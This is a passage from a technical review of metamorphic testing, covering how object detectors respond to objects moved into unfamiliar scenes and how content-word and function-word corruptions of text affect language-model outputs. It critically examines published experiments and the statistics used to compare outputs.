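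Detection was best at intermediate levels of fit. The table divides the pasted objects into five equal groups by NPMI and shows how the share with a candidate changed.

| NPMI of object and new scene | Change in share with a candidate |
|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% |

As a control, Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by a score based only on spelling. Detectors still missed more objects than in the original photographs, but the curves were flat, so the sorting procedure did not create the peak.

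They suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar scenes. A laptop pasted into an office may have the wrong lighting or size, and this may matter more than it would in a scene where the detector has no expectations. The decline may instead come from the choice of backgrounds. Offices usually contain chairs, books and screens, so an office photograph with no detectable objects is unusual, and the highest-scoring scenes may be less typical than their labels imply.

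### Whether pasting explains the losses

A pasted object can have a hard outline, a fringe of its old background, or light from the wrong side. Rosenfeld and colleagues named abrupt edges as a possible cause of the detection failures they observed. If such flaws are responsible, the results show how detectors react to poor image editing and provide little evidence about the effect of context.

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this by repeating the natural-background experiment with five levels of blending. At the crudest level, they pasted the object with a hard edge. At the others, they removed the fringe and softened the outline, and at the two strongest they also matched the object's brightness to the scene and blurred it slightly. The size of the loss varied, but the curves kept their general shape, so hard edges alone probably don't explain the results. But blending can't correct the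 perspective or the direction of the light, and the brightness matching and blurring also alter the target.

The table of NPMI groups also helps to judge the effect of pasting, because all five groups contain pasted objects. If pasting did the same damage in every scene, it could explain a loss of at most 3.6%, the loss in the best group, and the scene would account for most of the 22.5% loss in the worst group. But pasting probably does more damage in some scenes than in others. A sofa photographed under a lamp has more obvious lighting errors on a ski slope than in another living room, so some of the difference between groups may still be due to pasting.

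To avoid pasting, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs into five equal groups by how well they suited their scenes. Every detector did best on the middle group. Compared with that group, AP was 23% to 35% lower and missed objects were 29% to 66% more common in the group with the poorest fit. In the group with the best fit, AP was 6% to 14% lower and missed objects were 8% to 23% more common.

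These objects were really in their scenes, so pasting can't have caused the differences, and incorrect lighting or size can't explain the decline in well-matched scenes. Context may not be the cause either, because each group contains different objects. An object in an unusual place may also be small, partly hidden or of a rare type. Scenes that suit an object often contain many of them, such as crowded library shelves, where single books are hard to pick out.

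Pasting the same object into different scenes introduces flaws into the images. Sorting real photographs avoids these flaws but compares different objects. Since the two experiments agree, poorly matched scenes probably do affect detection, but the results don't reliably show how large the effect is or explain the decline in well-matched scenes. Photographing the same objects in several real places would avoid both problems.

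### Training on altered images

If detectors depend on familiar surroundings, training them on objects in unfamiliar ones might help. MetaOD's developers tried a version of this on a traffic-scene detector by adding images with inserted objects to its further training. Its mAP was 10.5 when the added images were ones that had caused errors and 8.6 when they were chosen without regard to errors, compared with 9.3 after further training on the original images alone. The evaluation set had only 100 photographs, and the training labels left out the inserted objects, so the procedure also taught the detector to ignore them.

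Zlotnikov and colleagues trained YOLO26M on about 118,000 COCO photographs, then trained eight more versions with about 11,000 altered images added. Each version used one kind of alteration, such as a new natural background, noise or rotation. On 990 unaltered test photographs, AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and missed objects fell by 8.9% to 22.0%. In all nine rows of the results, AP and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, so the two improvements are not independent, and one figure was probably calculated from the other.

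The benefit for objects in new scenes was smaller. Without altered training images, the detector kept 34.6% of its AP on natural backgrounds. Training with natural backgrounds raised this to 38.5%. Both figures are far below the 93% that YOLO26M kept in the main experiment, so the two setups must differ in some important way.

The article also reports that training with natural backgrounds improved performance on other kinds of alteration by 11.3 percentage points. This figure compares the new version's average over four alterations with the original's average over five, and the fifth, natural backgrounds, is by far the hardest. On the same four alterations, the new version averages 0.880 and the original 0.872, a gain of about 0.8 percentage points. Training on altered images may well help a detector with ordinary photographs, but these results are weak evidence that it makes the detector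 independent of context.

### Models that take a description of the object

The detectors in ContextShift can report only the 80 classes they learned. An open-vocabulary detector instead takes an object's name or description as text and looks for that object in the picture. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) tested such detectors on 42,312 samples, consisting of original images and copies with generated backgrounds. Both baseline detectors performed substantially worse on the altered set, and training for consistent answers across backgrounds reduced the drop.

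Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, left the photographs unaltered and asked about objects whose presence or absence was unexpected in the scene. They tested two open-vocabulary detectors and 18 vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Half of the 2,000 questions were about objects that were present but unexpected. To find these, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects in a photograph and kept the smaller ones that it wrongly predicted would be absent. The other half of the questions were about absent objects that would have suited the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field.

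| Model | Unexpected objects found | Absent objects correctly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 91.7% | 55.1% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 63.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (vision-language model) | 74.6% | 84.7% |

Grounding DINO found most of the unexpected objects, but it also falsely detected 45% of the absent ones. OWLv2 missed more than a third of the unexpected objects. Part of this difference depends on the confidence threshold, which was 0.25 for both detectors.

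Unexpected objects might be smaller, so Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size in the new test and in POPE, an older test with questions mostly about objects that suit the scene. GPT-5 found 68% of small objects in the new test and 78% in POPE. For large objects, the figures were 84% and 94%. Size therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the new test changes the object being asked about and keeps the scene, which is the reverse of the preserving relation. A train in an office may be a toy or a picture on the wall, either of which would be hard to recognise in any scene.

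Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, also changed the object, but they included a control. They used inpainting to replace an object in a COCO scene with one that suited the scene well, moderately or poorly, and asked vision-language models to name the object in that part of the picture. In the control, they replaced the object with another of the same kind, such as one laptop with another. Accuracy was about 80% for both the original objects and the control, so inpainting alone had little effect on accuracy on average. But in individual cases, *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that even convincing inpainting can lead a captioning model to name the wrong object.

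Accuracy fell from 80% to about 50% for new objects that suited the scene well, and to about 40% for those that suited it moderately or poorly. Poorer fit can therefore explain only about 10 points of the drop. The rest may be because the replacements were harder to name than common COCO objects.

Merlo and colleagues also kept the object and covered its surroundings with noise, which is a preserving test. When the object fit the scene poorly, accuracy rose as the noise increased, which suggests that the scene had misled the models. However, moderate noise also raised accuracy in most other conditions, so part of the gain may come from making the object stand out.

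In one test, researchers covered the objects with heavy noise. The models named the covered objects correctly more often when the surroundings were clear than when noise covered the whole picture, so some of their correct answers must have come from the surroundings.

Part of their analysis used VISIONS, a set of 1,136 photographs of real rooms in which the photographers had placed an object that either suited the room or looked out of place. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the small model examined in detail, directed more attention to the out-of-place objects in these photographs, as it had in the inpainted ones. Inpainting can't explain the pattern in VISIONS because these objects were physically present. However, attention shows only which image regions the model weighted more heavily, and a model can attend to an object and still name it wrongly.

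## Adapting the relations to language: content words and function words

After their two proposals for detectors, Tian and colleagues give one sentence to each relation for language:

- MR-5, the corrupting relation: if the tester corrupts only the content words of a sentence, the model should return a different result.
- MR-6, the preserving relation: if the tester keeps the content words and corrupts the function words, the model should return a similar result.

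In a footnote, Tian and colleagues describe these two relations, like the detector relations, as initial proposals, and they report no experiment on text. The wording differs from that of the image relations in two ways. MR-5 has no clause that accepts the same answer with less certainty, and MR-6 requires a "similar" result, whereas MR-2 requires the same label. A tester also has to decide which words count as content words and which as function words, and what to replace them with.

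### Sorting the words

A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, can sort most words into content words and function words. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, used the tagger spaCy to scramble the meaning of texts while keeping their grammar. They treat nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words and leave all other words unchanged. But spaCy gives names such as "Boston" a separate tag, so this list groups them with function words such as "the" and "of". *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes proper nouns among the nouns it replaces. This is better for these relations because a name is often the answer to a question.

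Some words are harder to classify as content or function words. The table shows the tags they usually get and how a tester who follows the tagger would classify them.

| Word | Usual tag | Side | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | particle | function | whether the film was good or "not good" |
| never | adverb | content | whether the film was good or "never good" |
| no, every | determiner | function | whether all the dogs barked or none |
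| must | auxiliary | function | whether visitors have to pay or may choose to |
| have | auxiliary or verb | either | "they have left" or "they have a dog" |

"Not" and "never" serve almost the same purpose, but MR-6 would corrupt one and keep the other. The tester can override the tagger with a fixed list of protected words, preferably written before seeing any results. However, once the list includes negation, quantifiers and "must", it is hard to justify leaving out "if", "without", "before" or "from".

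### Four ways to corrupt a word

The table shows four kinds of corruption applied to the earlier example, "The nurse quietly gave the old letter to her brother, but he did not open it." The symbol □ stands for a mask token.

| Corruption | Content words corrupted (MR-5) | Function words corrupted (MR-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The the to her, but he did not it. | nurse quietly gave old letter brother open |
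| Mask | The □ □ □ the □ □ to her □, but he did not □ it. | □ nurse quietly gave □ old letter □ □ brother, □ □ □ □ open □. |
| Invented words | The blenk trosely vope the ulk tibber to her grather, but he did not osen it. | Sha nurse quietly gave sha old letter ig hup brother, dut vo dag nim open ep. |
| Shuffling with words of the same class from other texts | The engine slowly sold the green river to her teacher, but he did not eat it. | A nurse quietly gave every old letter from his brother, and she could not open them. |

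Deletion is the simplest method, but it shortens the text and puts previously separated words next to each other. The sentence reads like a telegram without its function words, and its word order still suggests who gave what to whom. Deleting the content words instead leaves text that resembles almost nothing in a model's training data, so the answer may change because the input is odd, as with the black squares in the image experiments.

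Masking preserves the position of every word and suits models trained to fill in masked words. A model that only continues text usually has no mask token, so the tester has to type a stand-in such as a row of dashes. A model can also restore some masked words from their context. For example, hardly anything except an article or a possessive fits between "gave" and "old letter". "Not" is harder to restore because "he did finally open it" also works as a sentence.

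Invented words avoid both problems, and they allow Jabberwocky text, which keeps the original grammar but replaces the vocabulary. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits* does this for 750 sentences using Wuggy, a generator that matches each original word's length and its letter and sound patterns. The paper also makes versions with a single invented noun, verb or adjective, then uses a rule-based audit to confirm that each version replaces exactly one word of the intended class. A similar audit would be useful for MR-5 and MR-6, where a tagging error puts a word in the wrong class. It wouldn't detect problems caused by language models splitting unfamiliar words into pieces. For example, the invented adjective "gladdish" contains "glad", which may affect a sentiment classifier's output.

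For shuffling, Mita and colleagues pool the content words of a batch of texts by detailed tag, so that past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs and plural nouns replace plural nouns. The pool has to be large. Within the nurse sentence alone, only the three nouns could trade places, because "gave" and "open" have different tags. The tags don't record whether a verb takes an object, so "gave the old letter" could become "slept the green river", although Mita and colleagues say the method guarantees well-formed sentences.

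A more serious drawback for MR-5 is that the substitutes are real words with their own meanings. If "superb" replaces "excellent" in a review, a model is right to keep its answer. Shuffling function words can cause the opposite problem by changing the meaning. In the last row of the table, the sentence is still fluent and all its content words are intact, but the letters now come *from* the brother. The four methods serve the same purpose for text as the fills do for images, and a violation that occurs with several of them is harder to attribute to any one.

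### Function words that decide the answer

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels "The film was not good" as negative. The tester deletes the function words, which leaves "film good". A sensible classifier labels this text positive, which violates MR-6. A classifier that satisfies MR-6 gives both texts the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. Whenever the correct answers to the source and follow-up inputs differ, a model can satisfy the relation only by getting at least one of them wrong.

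Quantifiers give a second example. The text is "Every dog barked", and the question is whether Rex, one of the dogs, barked. If the tester replaces "every" with "no", which has the same tag and could easily come out of a shuffle, the correct answer changes from yes to no. If the tester masks "every" instead, the text no longer contains enough information, and the best answer is "can't tell". Under either edit, a model that still answers "yes" passes the test even though its answer is wrong.

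With prepositions, the verdict can even depend on how the user phrased the request. Suppose a travel assistant receives "flights from Boston to Denver". Swapping the two prepositions gives "flights to Boston from Denver", which keeps the content words in the same order, but the assistant should now search in the opposite direction. Deleting the prepositions gives "flights Boston Denver". Most people would guess that the first city is the departure point, so the assistant can reasonably keep its answer. But if the user had written "flights to Denver from Boston", which means the same as the original request, the deletion would leave "flights Denver Boston", and the same guess would reverse the trip. The assistant would therefore pass the deletion test with the first phrasing and fail it with the second.

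*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes an artificial language in which the content word "fep" means a coloured disc and the function word "blicket" means "repeat the preceding meaning three times". "Fep blicket" therefore means three discs. If the tester corrupts only "blicket", the content word is untouched, but the correct answer is no longer three discs.

Function words differ from a photograph's background because changing one can change the sentence's meaning. They show how the words around them relate to each other. In a photograph, the desk around a computer mouse can be evidence that the object is a mouse, but removing the desk doesn't turn the mouse into something else.

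The analogy holds for tasks that depend only on subject matter. "The central bank has raised its interest rate" belongs under finance even if the tester corrupts "the", "has" and "its". The analogy also holds fairly well for words that the grammar makes predictable, such as many articles. For sentiment, inference, question answering and instructions, the correct answer usually depends on what the sentence claims, so MR-6 is sound only if the tester first checks that the edit doesn't change that answer.

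### Agreement by chance

MR-5 has a different fault, which shows up when there are few possible answers. Suppose a classifier labels half of the source reviews "positive" and half "negative", and its output stops depending on the review once the tester corrupts every content word. That should be an ideal result for the corrupting relation.

If the classifier now calls everything negative, the half of the reviews that it labelled negative before keep their label and violate MR-5. If it picks a label at random, half of them keep their label again. In general, let pₖ be the share of source outputs with label k and qₖ the share of follow-up outputs with that label. When the two outputs are independent, the expected rate of agreement is

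A = Σ pₖqₖ, summed over all labels.

With two equally common source labels, A = 0.5(q₁ + q₂) = 0.5, whatever the classifier does with the corrupted text. With K equally common labels, A is 1/K, which would be 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The problem therefore hardly arises for the image classifiers that the relations were designed for. Uneven labels make the problem worse. If 80% of the outputs are positive both before and after the edit, A = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

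A tester can correct for this in the same way that kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If V is the observed violation rate, the part beyond chance is

(V − A)/(1 − A).

A rate of 60% on the balanced task then becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 20%. To check the calculated value of A, the tester can pair each source review with the corrupted version of a different review and count how often the two labels agree.

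MR-5 also lacks a certainty clause, which adds to the problem. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 for the original review and 0.52 for the corrupted one. The classifier has clearly reacted to the loss of the content words. This result would satisfy MR-1, but it violates MR-5 because the label is the same. If MR-5 included the order comparison that Manino and colleagues describe, the tester would accept either a new label or a lower certainty, C(x′) < C(x).

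Even then, some violations would occur by chance. If the certainty after corruption were another random draw from the certainties seen before corruption, it would be lower half the time, and the balanced task would still produce 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% violations. The real figure is probably smaller, because classifiers tend to be less certain about nonsense. However, the image experiments showed that a strange input can also make a model confident.

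Not every remaining violation is an error, either. Corrupting the content words of "The film was not good" might produce "The blenk was not ulk". "Negative" is a fair guess at the sentiment, because people say "not" more often in complaints than in praise.

### Relations that testers already use for text

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature up to June 2024 and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Most expect equivalent outputs, and the next largest group expects different ones. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, call these two kinds invariance relations and directional relations. Manino and colleagues also sort relations by the size of the edit, which may affect characters, words or whole sentences. These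 are some typical relations, with the word class that each edit touches:

| Edit | Size | Words affected | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell a word | character | either class | equivalent |
| Replace a word with a synonym | word | content | equivalent |
| Remove the keywords | word | mostly content | different |
| Add "not" | word | function | different |
| Exchange "before" and "after" | word | function | different |
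| Add or remove an irrelevant sentence | sentence | both classes | equivalent |
| Add a positive sentence to a review | sentence | both classes | more positive |

Synonym replacement changes only content words and should leave the answer the same, while negation changes only function words and should change the answer. By word class alone, this is the reverse of MR-5 and MR-6. Synonym replacement doesn't contradict MR-5, because a synonym isn't really a corruption, but negation does contradict MR-6. Karanam and Bhargav inserted "not" into about 200 short reviews, and their classifier changed its label for only 28.5% of them. They count the other 71.5% as failures, but under MR-6 all of those reviews would be passes.

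The expected output in this table depends on whether the edit changes the meaning in a way that matters for the task. Even synonyms need that check. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a sentiment score, although the label should stay positive.

The relation most similar to MR-5 removes keywords, which it selects by importance rather than by word class. In tests by Cho and colleagues, 39% of outputs violated this relation, compared with 18% across all relations. Chance agreement could account for part of the difference.

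Two relations for sentiment analysis resemble the original pair even more closely. The document's label should change if the tester deletes every sentence whose own label matches it, and stay the same if the tester deletes the sentences with a different label. The tester uses the model's own outputs to choose which sentences to delete, and so needs no annotations. However, the test checks only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, so a model that consistently labels "not good" as positive can pass both relations.

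### Choosing target words by task

The obvious fix is to select target words by what the task requires. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) provides a way to define what the task requires. One of its examples is the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which stays positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's. Another comes from natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The premise says that a difference compounds to a large sum over time, and the second sentence, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it because of "not". MR-6 would be wrong in both cases, because it would preserve "Spielberg" and corrupt "not".

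Joshi and colleagues describe each feature by two probabilities. For a feature x and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label stops being y when a different word replaces x, given a text that contains x and has label y.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the correct label becomes y when x goes into the text, given a text that lacks x and has some other label.

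Necessity and sufficiency both refer to the correct label, not to the model's output. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for a contradiction, because removing it usually changes the label, but adding it to a random sentence often doesn't produce a contradiction. In a movie review, the director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, while "The movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency for a positive label, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive.

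Joshi and colleagues suggest estimating a word's necessity by replacing it with others that fit the gap. If "not" is removed to leave "The film was □ good", a language model might fill the gap with "very", "quite" or "so" 80% of the time and "never" or "hardly" the other 20% (these figures are invented). Only the first group makes the sentence positive, so the necessity of "not" for the negative label would be 0.8.

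A tester can then treat words with high necessity as target features and words that are low on both measures as context. In "Spielberg's new film was not good", the targets are "not" and "good". A preserving edit could give "Varda's latest documentary was not good", which should still be negative. A corrupting edit could replace "not good" with an invented adjective, which should change the label or lower the certainty. If the tester removes only "not", the output should be positive, which is a more specific expectation than "different".

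Joshi and colleagues also show why this can't be done once for a whole vocabulary. The title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in a review that puts another film on a similar level to *Titanic*. Someone therefore has to judge the words in each sentence. Estimating the probabilities by experiment also requires people to label the altered texts, which brings back some of the manual work that metamorphic testing was meant to avoid.

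If the label changes when "not" is removed, the model uses "not", as it should, but this doesn't show whether the model relies on "not" *alone*. Testing that means keeping "not" and changing the rest, and the new words can also affect the result. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem when they studied the number of words that two sentences share. This overlap seemed to mislead one model badly on one set of sentence pairs, with 56.2% correct, and hardly at all on another, with 93.6%.

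Some datasets already include suitable marks. *ERASER* (2019) collects tasks such as sentiment analysis, inference and question answering in which people marked the snippets that support each answer. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the annotators of one inference dataset highlighted the important words and then used them to write an explanation. But annotators may mark only enough words to justify an answer, not all the words that support it. If a review contains ten compliments and the annotator marks three, the corrupting edit leaves the other seven, and the model still correctly outputs "positive". The same problem occurred in the photograph where the box surrounded only one of many sweets. Missing marks affect the preserving edit less, because the three marked compliments are enough to support the answer.

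*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies a more automatic approach, which uses explanations of the model's behaviour to guide the edits and then verifies the meaning of the edited text. This may well find more violations than editing words at random. But an explanation identifies the words the model used, which may not be the target features, the words it should use. If a classifier judges films by their directors, the explanation would point to "Spielberg", and a tester who treated that word as a target feature would preserve the cause of the fault.

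### Whole sentences as targets

For questions about a passage, the tester can avoid dividing sentences at all. The sentence that contains the answer becomes the target, and the sentences that have no bearing on the question become the context. Suppose the passage is:

The museum stands beside the river. It opened in 1931. The café serves lunch until three.

The question is when the museum opened. The tester can replace the sentence about the café with one about parking, and the answer should still be 1931. If the tester removes the second sentence, the model should say that the passage doesn't give the date. These two relations are much closer to the original pair for images. "Not", "every" and "from" stay with the words they belong to, and both follow-up inputs are ordinary English, so the model is less likely to react to odd replacement text.

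The tester still needs some care to separate the target from its context. "It opened in 1931" depends on the previous sentence to identify "it", so the tester has to keep both sentences or rewrite the target as "The museum opened in 1931". The new context also must not change the correct answer. Adding "The library opened in 1954" is a fair test because a good reader won't confuse the two buildings, but adding "The museum first opened in 1928" would make the passage contradict itself.

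Results from the corrupting relation are also harder to interpret for well-known facts. If the tester removes the year from a passage about the Eiffel Tower, a language model may still give the right answer because it learned the year in training. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Testers can avoid this problem by using invented people and places, whose dates the model can't have learned.

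### When two texts give a similar answer

MR-6 requires a "similar" result, which for a classifier can mean the same label. For free text, exact comparison works well only if the tester can limit the answers to a fixed list, or to a bare name or number.

Cho and colleagues used embedding similarity for their free-text tasks, with a threshold of 0.8 for similar answers and 0.4 for dissimilar ones. They chose these values by looking at sample outputs and keeping 75% of the true violations. They examined 967 reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul".

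Many of the other false alarms came from the way outputs were compared. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from failing to recognise that "unknown" and a similar reply mean the same thing. This matters for the corrupting relation, where "unknown" is often the right answer after the edit. In a task about how two people are related, the model described Charles II as the "son" of Charles I in one output and as his "successor" in the other. Both are correct, but the similarity score treated them as different.

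Embeddings can also miss real differences. *MeTMaP* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with a different structure, and a sentence that contradicts the original in nearly the same words. One group contrasts "I appreciate it" with "I do not appreciate it". Of 203 combinations of an embedding model and a distance measure, the best was right only 41.51% of the time. Ordinary answers should be easier to compare, since these groups were designed to be difficult. But corrupting function words tends to produce pairs with similar wording and opposite meanings, so a check based on embedding scores may pass a reversed answer under MR-6.

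The tester can instead use another language model to judge whether two answers to the same question mean the same thing. Because the judge can use the question, it is more likely to accept both "son" and "successor". But it can also share the weakness under test, and a judge that overlooks "not" will approve answers from a model with the same fault. Before relying on a judge, the tester should try it on pairs of answers with known verdicts, including many that differ only in negation, numbers or direction. The judge should preferably be a different model from the one under test.

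None of these comparisons can tell a real change from a random one. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and the edit has no effect on this. Two independent runs will still disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

If each input were run only once, nearly a third of the tests would violate the preserving relation through randomness alone. The same randomness helps the model under the corrupting relation, because in a third of the tests the output changes even though the edit had no effect.

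Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each to see how often this happens. They found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. That seems too optimistic, since the other 38% failed in five or fewer. They also reran only the failures, so the figures don't cover tests that passed by luck.

Setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero removes most of the variation but not always all of it. A more reliable method is to run both inputs many times and compare how often each answer occurs. If "yes" appears in 16 of 20 runs before the edit and 15 of 20 after it, there is no sign of an effect. If the count drops to 4, chance is a very unlikely explanation. When the model outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers, the tester can compare those directly instead.

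## Experiments that alter content words or function words

No published experiment appears to test MR-5 or MR-6 as Tian and colleagues worded them. Researchers have removed, masked and replaced content words and function words for other reasons, mostly to find out what language models learn from grammar. Some altered only the text given to a trained model, while others altered the training text. MR-5 and MR-6 compare two outputs of one model, so they concern changes at test time. Changing the training text instead produces a second model and shows what it can learn from the remaining words.

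### Deleting function words from prompts

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured the accuracy of four models on two benchmarks after deleting small words and punctuation. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong hides simple facts, such as where a character went, in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. The researchers deleted common function words, known as stop words, in one version and only the articles in another. For the last column of the table, they asked GPT-4o to delete stop words and punctuation where this would not alter the meaning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

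| Benchmark and model | Original | No stop words | No punctuation | No articles | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
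| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Deleting the stop words lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points. That is a large drop for models that started not far above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3 8B fell from 18.0 points above that level to 11.5.

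MR-6 is about changed answers, which accuracy reveals only in part. If accuracy is a before the edit and a′ after it, the share of correct answers that became wrong is at least

(a − a′)/a.

Removing stop words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU from 43.0% to 36.5%, so at least 15% of its correct answers, (43.0 − 36.5)/43.0, became wrong. The true share is higher if some wrong answers became right, because each of those gains offsets a loss in the accuracy figure. Across the four models, the minimum share ranges from 8% to 15% on MMLU and from 11% to 20% on BABILong. These are minimum violation rates for MR-6 if removing the stop words did not change the correct answers to the questions.

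That condition is doubtful, since stop-word lists usually include "not" and many prepositions. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives an example of what deletion can do. In one sentence Cinderella looked *for* a slipper hidden *in* the castle, and in the other she looked *at* a slipper hidden *by* it. Without the stop words, both read "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". Suppose a model is asked whether she can see the slipper, and it answers no for the first sentence and yes for the second. After the deletion the two inputs are identical, so unless the model answers at random, it gives the same answer to both and violates MR-6 for one of the sentences, regardless of its reading ability.

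Articles are safer to delete because they seldom determine the answer. Deleting them lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, so most of the loss from deleting stop words came from words other than articles. On BABILong, the change ranged from a 3.4-point drop to a 0.1-point gain.

GPT-4o's selective deletions were supposed to leave the meaning intact, yet accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial words matter for the models' performance, but their instructions to GPT-4o weaken this conclusion. If deleting every stop word would change the meaning, they told it to delete the ones that contributed least, so it could remove words that contributed something. On BABILong, two models also did worse after GPT-4o's deletions than after every stop word and punctuation mark was deleted. GPT-4o may have damaged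 other parts of these long texts while rewriting them.

Deleting a function word might worsen a model's answers even when the sentence keeps its meaning. In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal state at a single token. This worked best from articles, similar words and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns. The models may therefore store a summary of what they have read so far at articles, punctuation and similar tokens. Deleting "the" would then also remove a place where the model stores that summary. A control that deleted the same number of content words would help show how much of the loss is specific to function words, but none of the versions included one.

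A model can also give too little weight to function words, as the sentiment classifier did when it mostly ignored the "not" inserted by Karanam and Bhargav. MR-6 would count the classifier's unchanged labels as passes and many of the changed answers on MMLU as violations. Neither result shows whether the model interpreted the words correctly.

### Training on altered function words

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, altered function words in training and at test time. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on several versions of Wikipedia, three times for each version. Their list of 116 function words covers articles and similar words, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries. It leaves out pronouns because removing them would remove the subjects and objects of sentences.

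The test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error. A model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing gives 50%. Yang and colleagues altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text:

| Function words in the text | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| natural English | 72.7% |
| reduced to five, one for each grammatical class | 70.9% |
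| each replaced by ten invented words | 69.7% |
| moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7% |
| determined by the next word | 67.4% |
| shuffled at random | 67.0% |
| none | 60.7% |

The last two rows separate the effect of a function word's identity from the effect of its position. Shuffling the function words among their original positions lowered the score by 5.7 points compared with natural English, and removing them lowered it by another 6.3. The position of a function word therefore seems to help about as much as its identity, presumably because it marks where a phrase begins or ends.

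The test-time experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues took the trained models and either deleted the function words from the test sentences or masked them by blocking all attention to and from those tokens. Masking hides a word's identity but keeps its place in the sentence, while deletion removes both and lowered accuracy more overall. Deletion caused the largest drop in the models trained on natural English. The effects of masking varied more between training runs, and they were not statistically significant for two of the altered versions of the text.

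The choice of corruption can therefore determine whether a model passes MR-6, much as the choice of fill can with images. A model may pass when the tester masks the function words and fail when the tester deletes them.

BLiMP is also a fairer basis for MR-6 than MMLU, because Yang and colleagues checked that the questions could still be answered after the edit. They excluded pairs in which the correct choice depended on a function word, as well as pairs that became identical. For example, "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" become "dogs bark" and "dogs barks", which still differ. A model that now prefers the wrong sentence has made a mistake, but text without function words is so unusual that the mistake may be weak evidence of how the model reads ordinary English.

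Combining the two experiments could show how much unfamiliar text lowers a model's score. A model trained on text without function words still reaches only 60.7%. If a normally trained model scores lower on the same stripped sentences, the difference is probably due to unfamiliarity, since both models receive the same words. Jain and colleagues used the same logic when they retrained an image classifier on pictures with black patches.

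### Restoring text from its grammar

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced the content words in English passages with invented ones and asked large language models to translate the resulting Jabberwocky text back. They used the same substitute for a word throughout a passage and kept endings such as "-ing" and "-ed".

One passage explains that federal law in the United States overrides state law. "Federal law" became "sprarb phlaint" and "state law" became "strith phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro restored nearly the whole explanation. Its main error was in the example, where it changed labels on medical devices to labels on cigarettes.

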